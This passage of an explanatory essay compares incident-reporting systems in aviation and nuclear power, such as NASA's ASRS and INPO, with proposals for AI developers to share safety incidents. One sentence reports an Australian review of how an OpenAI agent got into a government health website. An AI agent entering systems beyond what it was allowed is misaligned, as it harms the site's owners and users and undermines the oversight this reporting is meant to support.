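The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American pilots and other aviation staff, grew out of a crash that repeated another airline's near miss. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

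The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA keeps the pilots anonymous, and the FAA gives them limited immunity from penalties, which doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and sends urgent alerts to airlines, manufacturers or the FAA.

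Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. It is harder to show that reporting prevents accidents. Fatal crashes have become much rarer since the 1970s, but airlines also introduced better instruments and training. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports can't show how often a hazard occurs.

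AI developers lack several things that make the American scheme work. No AI regulator routinely penalises individual engineers, so none can offer them a waiver in return for a report. Engineers are more likely to fear their employer, and NASA's scheme cannot stop a company from dismissing someone. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them said they believed it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

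Governments could provide some of the missing protection. An Australian review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website recommended exploring safeguards for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendations, but its plan for compulsory reporting doesn't yet address whether officials could use a report for other purposes, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

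### How nuclear operators enforce warnings

The nuclear industry had an even closer equivalent of a withheld finding. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the problem in time. In February 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to send operators new instructions, but it didn't. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

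This case nearly meets all five conditions for blaming secrecy, although the company seems to have lost track of the warning rather than hidden it. The owners of Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island also weren't competing for customers. Their supplier linked them, as Irregular linked AI developers in 2026.

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. INPO studies incidents at every plant and sends its members recommendations. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant, checks whether it has followed the recommendations and gives it a confidential score. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the scores when it sets premiums, so a company that ignores recommendations may pay higher premiums.

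INPO therefore deals with the fourth condition, whether a warning changes what the recipient does. The Forum passes on information, but the agreement doesn't appear to assign anyone to check whether members act on it.

The industry's record improved greatly after 1979. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 but less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules and operators replaced equipment. INPO's inspectors also missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse. Workers discovered it in 2002.

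In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that INPO worked because every company feared another accident would ruin them all. AI developers have some of this fear, since one company's break-in can bring investigations and regulation for the rest. But most nuclear companies had local monopolies in INPO's early years, so they lost no sales by helping each other. They also knew the government could shut a plant if INPO's persuasion failed. AI developers compete for the same customers, have no common insurer with similar influence, and don't need a licence to keep running a model.

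### Plans for a new body

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible ways to improve AI security. They put information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Under this proposal, developers, other companies and governments would exchange incident reports, threat intelligence and security lessons through dedicated systems. The White House's AI Action Plan had made a similar proposal in July 2025, calling for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security.

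Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which could profit from some of the paper's other recommendations, such as standards for security testing. They disclosed this, and RAND, a research organization that employs several other contributors, arranged an independent review. The ranking is still only a small group's opinion and is not based on any measurement of what a centre would achieve.

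Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than build new institutions, because he thinks it would be faster. His argument is reasonable for news of attacks, since companies and officials already know whom to call. It is weaker for training accidents and failed techniques, which the existing channels barely cover. A centre devoted to security threats might neglect them too. Such a centre could do more for rivals if it admitted evaluators and smaller developers and accepted reports of hazards that involve no attacker.

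Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), it would accredit auditors and write rules for how developers report safety incidents. Its first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models.

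*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the plan is modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry because federal law requires most of them to belong and a government agency oversees FINRA. The new authority would begin without government oversight, so developers that disliked its rules could presumably leave and keep selling their models. Its rules could still improve on the Forum's agreement if they required members to tell each other what caused an incident and set a deadline for doing so.
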